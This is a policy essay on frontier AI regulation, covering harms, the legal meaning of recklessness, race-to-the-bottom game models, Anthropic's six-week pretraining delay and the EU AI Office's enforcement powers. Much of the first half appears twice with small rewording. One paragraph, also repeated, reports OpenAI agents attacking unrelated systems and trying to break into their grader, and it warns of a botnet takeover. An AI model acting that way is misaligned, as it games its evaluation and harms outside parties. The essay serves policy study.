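# Can national regulators prevent reckless frontier AI development, and which institutional designs would do it?

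## What would a frontier AI regulator have to prevent?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A single model can write software, work through problems in biology or mathematics, and act as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little human help. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near this level of capability. Only a few companies qualify, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States. Chinese developers are some months behind.

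Whether a public body can successfully regulate frontier AI companies depends on what it has to prevent. Governments have argued since 2023 about whether such a body should set safety rules and enforce them. OpenAI advocated licensing that year, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The US federal government has since opposed state regulation of frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois have passed bills anyway. The European Union covers the largest models in its AI Act.

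### The harms, and when they arise

A frontier AI regulator would mainly have to prevent three kinds of severe harm. In misuse, a person uses a model to commit a serious crime, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. In loss of control, a model pursues goals nobody gave it, and the people responsible cannot readily correct or stop it. In theft, an outsider copies the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output for a given input, and can then run it without the developer's safeguards.

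In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a small loss of control. By his account, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the "grader" that scored their work. The incident injured nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks this could happen within 6 to 12 months, though that timeline is one executive's guess.

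The current US bills that CSIS compared all define a catastrophe by a high threshold, above 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. They all cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with minimal human control, and most also cover loss of control. European legislators also include disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. Drafters usually identify the companies to regulate by the amount of computation used to train a model, sometimes combined with its cost or the company's revenue.

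Harm can arise during a model's training, internal use or release. In training, a developer uses large amounts of data and computing power to adjust the model's weights. Internal use takes place inside the company, before or without public release, as when engineers have the model write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Release gives customers, or anyone, access to the model.

Strangers mostly can't misuse a model until it is released, but a spy can steal its weights as soon as they exist. Alek Westover, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, adds in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) that poor security can leak a company's algorithmic discoveries to people who will use them harmfully, even if the company never builds a dangerous model. Loss of control can also cause damage before release, if agents attack outside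 systems during a test. A regulator with authority only over releases would therefore often act too late, an arrangement Westover compares to driving towards a cliff with a plan to brake near the edge.

### Recklessness, negligence and reasonable risk

"Reckless" has a fairly exact meaning in criminal law. The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for criminal statutes, and many US states drew on it. Under section 2.02(2)(c), a person who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of harm is reckless if the disregard is also a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation, given the purpose of the conduct and what the actor knows. Reckless AI development, in this sense, means training, using or releasing a model while consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk of grave harm.

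The Code's next paragraph defines a negligent person as one who should have seen such a risk but did not. The civil standard is usually lower and requires only a failure to take reasonable care. Amodei wants AI companies to be liable for harm under that civil standard, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Both Amodei and Mowshowitz think that liability alone is not enough.

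Suppose a model can give real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. A developer is negligent if it releases the model without checking for this ability. It is reckless if its own biologists report that the safeguards fail within an hour and it releases the model anyway to beat a rival's launch. It takes a reasonable risk, even if something goes wrong later, if it repairs the safeguards until its testers can no longer get through, monitors its users, and judges the remaining risk small compared with the model's value to medicine.

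Because the definition of recklessness depends on what a developer knows, a rule against recklessness alone would encourage companies to stay ignorant. A company that runs no evaluations (tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold) learns nothing that it could consciously disregard. Somebody therefore has to make developers run evaluations.

"Unjustifiable" is the harder word to apply. A comment on the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives the usual justification with rough numbers: if things have about an 80% chance of going right in your hands and a 60% chance in anyone else's, stopping alone is a bad bet. By that reasoning, accepting a one-in-five chance of disaster is the responsible choice. Every developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can reason the same way, and they cannot all be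 right. A regulator that binds all of them greatly weakens the argument, because stopping would no longer mean leaving a rival to take a larger risk.

### What a regulator can do

A regulator can do five things about these risks:

- demand information, such as test results, security plans and reports of incidents;
- test models, with its own staff or through contractors;
- permit, so that a developer may not train, use or release a model until officials agree;
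- order a developer to repair a safeguard, withdraw a model or stop a training run;
- punish, with fines or heavier penalties.

Permission, orders and punishment all need a standard, meaning a requirement that officials can use to judge whether a developer's conduct or model complies. Without one, a refusal of permission rests only on an official's opinion and will probably fare badly in court. Officials can start collecting information and testing models before they have a standard, and this is how they learn enough to write one. But information and testing only change what people know, so somebody also needs the power to stop a developer that carries on after a bad test result.

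Amodei now asks for most of this list. His proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) include compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, as well as a government power to block releases and internal training or use that pose an unacceptable risk. In a response from the AI Futures Project, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland supports the blocking power but expects contested judgment calls whenever officials use it, because the science of risk assessment is still so weak.

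### Why a developer takes more risk than the public would accept

A company might release a model recklessly partly because it would bear only part of the harm. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion can earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model early, at a 2% risk of a disaster that costs the world $5 trillion. The disaster would bankrupt the company, but its shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. Their expected loss is therefore $10 billion, less than the $20 billion they would gain. The expected loss to the world is $100 billion.

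The same arithmetic can also justify moving faster. Companies capture only part of the good their products do, and Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If the early release brought the public $150 billion of benefits that the developer didn't capture, the public should want it to go ahead. This is a strong general argument for light regulation. A regulator must therefore target unjustified risk, because minimising every kind of risk would mean losing many of these benefits.

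A developer's fear of being overtaken can also drive it to take risks it would prefer to avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a simple game.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ* with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, which they call enmity, runs from 0 for a team that does not care who wins to 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger *µ* is, the more the race depends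 on capability rather than on skipping precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning, instead of watching another team win, is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the gain from trimming is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is the added chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. Teams keep trimming until gain and cost are equal. That happens at

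*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if *µ* is at least *en*. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and it is 80%. No team in the example wants a disaster or misjudges the odds.

When every team knows every team's capability, only the gap *Δ* between the best team and the runner-up matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − *Δ*, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses exactly that level. A leader with a rival close behind therefore takes almost no precautions. In the remaining case, each team knows only its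 own capability, and the weaker teams take the fewest precautions.

Putting *µ* = 1 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

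More teams make the race more dangerous in every column. At higher values of *µ*, there is an exception when each team knows only its own capability, because a larger field makes a weak, corner-cutting winner less likely. Less enmity always helps, and when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, halving enmity reduces the danger exactly as much as halving the number of teams. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities adds danger, and the race is safest when teams don't know even their own.

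### What the race model leaves out

The percentages are not forecasts. In the model, each team chooses its level of safety once and then learns the outcome. The model has no second generation of AI systems, no near misses to learn from, no theft and no regulator. It also leaves out harm to people outside the race, so it isolates the fear of being overtaken. The most serious omission is probably that teams cannot react to one another during the race, because those reactions might make restraint possible.

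*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate slower than a firm's top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and keeping pace with safety knowledge are both stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

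Their worked example falls in the intermediate range. By the paper's formulas, two level firms each earn a payoff of 0.40 if both keep pace with safety for good and 0.345 if both race, so both would rather slow down. But a firm slightly in the lead earns 0.340 if it slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing, while the rival never slows. It gives up its lead for a short period of safety, and would have done better to race from the start. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits, and note that firms that cared about wider losses would slow down more readily. Some dangers are therefore large enough to alarm the public but too small to make a company that answers to its shareholders slow down.

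The two papers disagree about the effects of information. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm that hides its internal progress until release can build a lasting lead before its rival can respond. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports an intermediate finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues that revealing capabilities lowers risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners all but guarantees victory. I think the disagreement is about what the knowledge is used for.

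## What would a frontier AI regulator have to prevent?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A single model can write software, work through problems in biology or mathematics, and act as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little human help. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest level of general capability. There are only a few, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, with Chinese developers some months behind.

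Governments have argued since 2023 about whether a public body should set and enforce safety rules for frontier AI companies. OpenAI openly advocated licensing that year, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The US federal government has since opposed state regulation of frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois have passed bills anyway. The European Union covers the largest models in its AI Act. Whether a regulator can succeed depends on what it has to prevent.

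### The harms, and when they arise

A frontier AI regulator would mainly have to prevent three kinds of severe harm. Misuse is when someone uses a model to commit a serious crime, such as launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Loss of control is when a model pursues goals that nobody gave it, and the people responsible cannot readily correct or stop it. Theft is when an outsider copies a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it responds to an input, and can then run the model without the developer's safeguards.

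Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a small loss of control in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). By his account, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the "grader" that scored their work. The incident injured nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He guesses that this could happen within 6 to 12 months.

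All the current US bills that CSIS compared set a high threshold for catastrophe, somewhere above 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. They all cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with minimal human control. Most also cover loss of control. European legislators cover a wider range of harms, including disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. Drafters often identify the companies that the rules cover by the amount of computation used to train a model, sometimes together with its cost or the company's revenue.

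Harm can arise during a model's training, internal use or release. During training, the developer uses large amounts of data and computing power to adjust the model's weights. In internal use, which happens before or without public release, the developer's engineers have the model write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Release gives customers, or anyone, access to the model.

Most misuse by outsiders happens after a model is released, but a spy can steal its weights as soon as they exist. Alek Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, adds that poor security can leak a company's algorithmic discoveries to people who will use them harmfully, even if the company never builds a dangerous model. Loss of control can also happen before release, since agents can attack outside systems during a test. A regulator with authority only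 over releases would often act too late. Westover, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, compares that arrangement to driving towards a cliff with a plan to brake near the edge.

### Recklessness, negligence and reasonable risk

"Reckless" has a fairly exact meaning in criminal law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for criminal statutes, and many US states drew on it. The Code defines a person as reckless if they "consciously disregard[] a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of harm (section 2.02(2)(c)). The disregard must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation, given the purpose of the conduct and what the person knows. By this definition, reckless AI development means training, using or releasing a model while knowingly disregarding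 a substantial and unjustifiable risk of grave harm.

The Code's next paragraph defines a negligent person as one who should have seen such a risk but did not. Civil courts usually set a lower bar, requiring only a failure to take reasonable care. Amodei wants AI companies to be liable for harm under this civil standard. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes that passage with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though both men think liability alone is not enough.

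Suppose a model can give real help to someone who wants to make a pathogen. A developer that releases it without checking for this danger is negligent. A developer is reckless if it reads its own biologists' report that the safeguards fail within an hour and releases the model anyway to beat a rival's launch. A developer takes a reasonable risk, even if something goes wrong later, if it repairs the safeguards until its testers can no longer get through, monitors its users, and judges the remaining risk small compared with the model's value to medicine.

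Recklessness, as defined here, depends on what a developer knows. Evaluations test what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. A company that runs none learns nothing that it could consciously disregard, so a rule against recklessness alone would reward companies for not testing. Someone therefore also has to require developers to run evaluations.

"Unjustifiable" is harder to pin down. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's (2026) forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gave the usual justification with rough numbers. If things have about an 80% chance of going right in your hands and a 60% chance in anyone else's, stopping alone is a bad bet. That reasoning makes a one-in-five chance of disaster the responsible choice. Every developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can reason the same way, and they cannot all be right. A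 regulator that binds all of them greatly weakens the argument, because a company that holds back is no longer leaving development to a rival it considers riskier.

### What a regulator can do

A regulator can do five things about these risks:

- demand information, such as test results, security plans and reports of incidents;
- test models, with its own staff or through contractors;
- permit, so that a developer may not train, use or release a model until officials agree;
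- order a developer to repair a safeguard, withdraw a model or stop a training run;
- punish, with fines or heavier penalties.

Permission, orders and punishment all need a standard, meaning a requirement that officials can use to judge whether a developer's conduct or model complies. Without one, a refusal rests only on an official's opinion and will probably fare badly in court. Information and testing can begin without a full standard, and officials use them to learn enough to write one. But they only change what people know, so someone also needs the power to stop a developer that carries on after seeing a bad test result.

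Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now asks for most of this list. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, and a government power to block any release, internal training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk. In the AI Futures Project's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) supports the blocking power but expects contested judgment calls whenever officials use it, because the science of risk assessment is still so weak.

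### Why a developer takes more risk than the public would accept

AI developers may take reckless risks partly because they bear only part of the harm. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion can earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model early, at a 2% risk of a disaster that costs the world $5 trillion. The disaster would bankrupt the company, but its shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. Their expected loss is therefore $10 billion, so the early release pays for them even though the expected loss to the world is $100 billion.

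The same arithmetic can favour speed. Companies also capture only part of the good their products do, and Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If the early release brought the public $150 billion of benefits that the developer didn't capture, the public should want it to go ahead. This is a strong general argument for light regulation. It also means that a regulator must target unjustified risk, because trying to minimise all risk would sacrifice large benefits.

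Developers also fear being overtaken by rivals, which can drive them to take risks they would prefer to avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a simple game.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ* with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so more safety lowers it, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, which they call enmity, runs from 0 for a team that does not care who wins to 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger *µ* is, the more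 the race depends on capability rather than on skipping precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning, instead of watching another team win, is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the gain from trimming is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is the added chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. Teams keep trimming until gain and cost are equal. That happens at

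*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if *µ* is at least *en*. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and it is 80%. No team in the example misjudges the odds.

When every team can see every capability, only the gap *Δ* between the best team and the runner-up matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. It then expects a payoff of about *s* − *Δ*, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile when *s* is at or below *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*. A leader with a close rival therefore chooses very little safety. In the remaining case, where each team knows only its own capability, the weaker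 teams choose the least safety.

Putting *µ* = 1 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

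More teams make the race more dangerous in every column. At higher values of *µ*, there is an exception when each team knows only its own capability, because a larger field makes a weak, corner-cutting winner less likely. Less enmity makes the race safer, and when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, halving enmity reduces the danger exactly as much as halving the number of teams. Surprisingly, knowing about capabilities adds danger, and teams are safest when they don't know even their own.

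### What the race model leaves out

The percentages are not forecasts. In the model, each team chooses its level of safety once and then learns the outcome. The model leaves out later generations of AI systems, near misses that teams could learn from, theft and regulation. It also leaves out harm to people outside the race, so it isolates the fear of losing. The most serious omission is probably that teams cannot react to one another during the race, because reacting might make restraint possible.

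*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose their speed of development at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm's top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

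Their worked example falls in the intermediate range. Two level firms each earn a payoff of 0.40, by the paper's formulas, if both permanently keep pace with safety, against 0.345 if both race, so both would rather slow down. But if a firm slightly in the lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, and resumes racing once the rival catches up, it earns 0.340. It has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and would have done better to race from the start. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits, and note that firms that cared about wider losses would slow down more readily. Some dangers are therefore large enough to alarm the public but not to make a company that answers to its shareholders slow down.

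The two models reach opposite conclusions about secrecy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its internal progress until release can build a lasting lead before its rival can respond. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports an intermediate finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues, that revealing capabilities lowers risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners all but guarantees victory. The two models seem to disagree because firms use knowledge of a rival's progress differently in each. The leader in a single sprint uses it to judge how close the pursuer is, while a firm in a long contest can use it to catch a rival that has stopped cooperating. Frontier developers have competed through many generations of AI models, so the long contest is probably the better guide, at least until one of them believes that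 the final sprint has begun.

There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), more than 300 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved the player one step forward. Unsafe moved the player one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but carried a growing risk of a setback for that player alone. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and players often chose Unsafe even when it was 90%.

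The experiment supported neither of the hypotheses the two researchers had registered in advance. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In later, exploratory analyses, the most reliable predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, trailing was associated with more Unsafe choices, but the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The players were also volunteers in a game, and their behavior may not match that of a company's board.

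### Is one careful company enough?

Anthropic has long offered a more hopeful account of competition, which Amodei calls the Race to the Top. In this account, a company that behaves responsibly attracts staff and customers, and its competitors copy the practice to win them back. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join Anthropic, and says those companies almost always take an interest. This is plausible for practices that are easy to adopt. It is much less plausible for going slowly, because the time a careful company gives up helps its rivals. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence.

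A test case came on 30 November 2026, when ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Anthropic had put off its next training run. According to the passage of Amodei's essay that StanislavKrym reproduces, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first large phase of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). No incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

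That may well be true of Anthropic's position in the race, but the effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive looks tiny. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's modelling puts the median delay at 2 to 3 days, and thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. Anthropic is holding back one training run while the rest of its research continues.

Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it applies each new frontier model to research on improving future models. This would do more if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid automation, and Lifland expects that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, because researchers would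 carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two". These estimates all rest on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is weak confirmation, but no plausible correction turns a few days into a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) had earlier likened Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but he changed the 50 to 85 after reading the 14-day offer.

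The value of a delay also depends on how the developer uses it. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights harder to steal, the risk of theft falls however fast its rivals move. But the public cannot easily check how it uses the time. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the weeks on later stages of training anyway.

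In September, Amodei proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competitors would face legal difficulties in arranging some of that coordination among themselves, and Amodei writes that it "will require government support". Amodei does not claim that one company's restraint is enough, and rejects halting development entirely, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

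## What can the EU's AI Office compel, and what has it done?

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including frontier models. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in Europe, wherever it is headquartered. The Office and the Commission can demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines. Developers do not need a licence from them to train or release a model.

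The Act calls these companies providers. Since 2 August 2025, every provider has had to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

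The AI Office could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to a Commission announcement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

### From a question to a fine

The European Commission's mildest power is to request information. *Article 91* lets the Commission ask a provider for the documents the Act requires the provider to keep, or for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

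If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The Office may also go straight to an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing and demand access through an API (the interface that lets customers' software use a model) or other technical means, including source code.

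A tester can learn fairly little from source code without the model's weights. The European Commission addressed this in July with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure. Officials may demand the weights, access to the machines that host the model, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. They may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record their tests, presumably partly to stop a developer from studying the tests and training a model to pass them.

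The European Commission can also "request" measures from a provider, which risks a fine if it ignores the request. The Commission's text of *Article 93* allows three kinds of measure, all of which must be necessary and appropriate. The Commission may ask a provider to meet its duties on documentation, copyright and training data. It may ask for measures against a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has already raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and although this is the harshest measure, the Article adds no further condition. A court would probably still expect strong evidence before it upheld a recall.

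Many cases may end in a settlement. During talks with the AI Office, the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the rules. If the provider breaks its promise, the Commission can reopen proceedings.

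The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market if it poses an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the provider has broken the Act. This is the closest the Commission comes to blocking a release in advance. The power may be legally fragile, because Articles 91 to 93 of the Act contain no separate power to order interim measures, and a developer could argue that the Commission has exceeded the powers legislators gave it.

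The last of these powers is to impose fines, which the European Commission's text of *Article 101* caps at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules, refusing information or supplying false information, ignoring a requested measure, and denying access to a model. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. With a lower ceiling, a company with something bad to hide could save money by refusing to answer.

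To fine a provider, the Commission must show that it acted intentionally or negligently. Because negligence is enough, a company gains little by choosing not to test. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. If it imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the conduct to act, and each formal step it takes restarts the five-year period, normally up to ten years in total.

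### Does the Act reach unreleased models?

Lawyers disagree about how much the AI Office can do before a model is released. The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the enforcement powers apply to models still in testing. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company places a product on the market.

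Both may be right, because a duty can begin before the power to enforce it is much use. An order to withdraw a model from the European market has no effect on a model that a developer uses only internally in California. Requests for information are probably less limited, because a frontier developer usually has an earlier model on sale in Europe, and the Commission can at least question the developer as the provider of that model.

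Even for released models, withdrawal is a crude remedy. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a provider can tell officials it has shut a model down and is using a different one. Pandit would rather have regulators specify the fixes they could demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer has dealt with a safety problem.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

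The Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but leaves most of the method open. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the AI Office developed with companies and other interested groups, fills in the detail. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Under the safety chapter, companies commit to reassess risks after a serious incident, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

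Signing the Code is voluntary and changes only how a company demonstrates compliance with its legal duties. A signatory can show that it carries out the Code's measures, while a non-signatory has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. According to Christoph, the Commission promises in its guidelines to place more trust in signatories, and warns other providers to expect more requests for information and to have to answer them in more detail. Christoph names Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed.

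The Code also affects fines. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider a provider's commitments under the Code when setting a fine, but does not specify whether they should raise or lower it. A company that kept its commitments could reasonably hope for a smaller fine, though not immunity, and one that signed and then ignored them might do worse than a company that never signed. Breaking the Code is not an offence under Article 101, but a signatory that did so would need to explain how it had otherwise met the Act's requirements.

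### The requests of August 2026

Accounts of the AI Office's first formal requests for information differ on dates and numbers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, says they went out on 24 August. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives 1 September, the date the Commission publicly confirmed that it had already sent the letters. The Commission did not name the recipients, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quotes a spokesman as saying there were more than 30 companies, in the US, Europe and Asia.

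That figure can easily mislead, because there were two sets of requests, as Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with the copyright rules, but only some developers of the most advanced models received safety questions. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider, because it had been in close dialogue with some for months.

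The safety questions covered three subjects:

- how the developer stops people, or an AI, from stealing its models, including by physical security;
- how much access it gives outside evaluators, and what it does with safety advice from outside;
- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't answer one, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not answering. Articles 91 and 101 don't contain this two-stage rule, so the Commission seems to have chosen the procedure itself.

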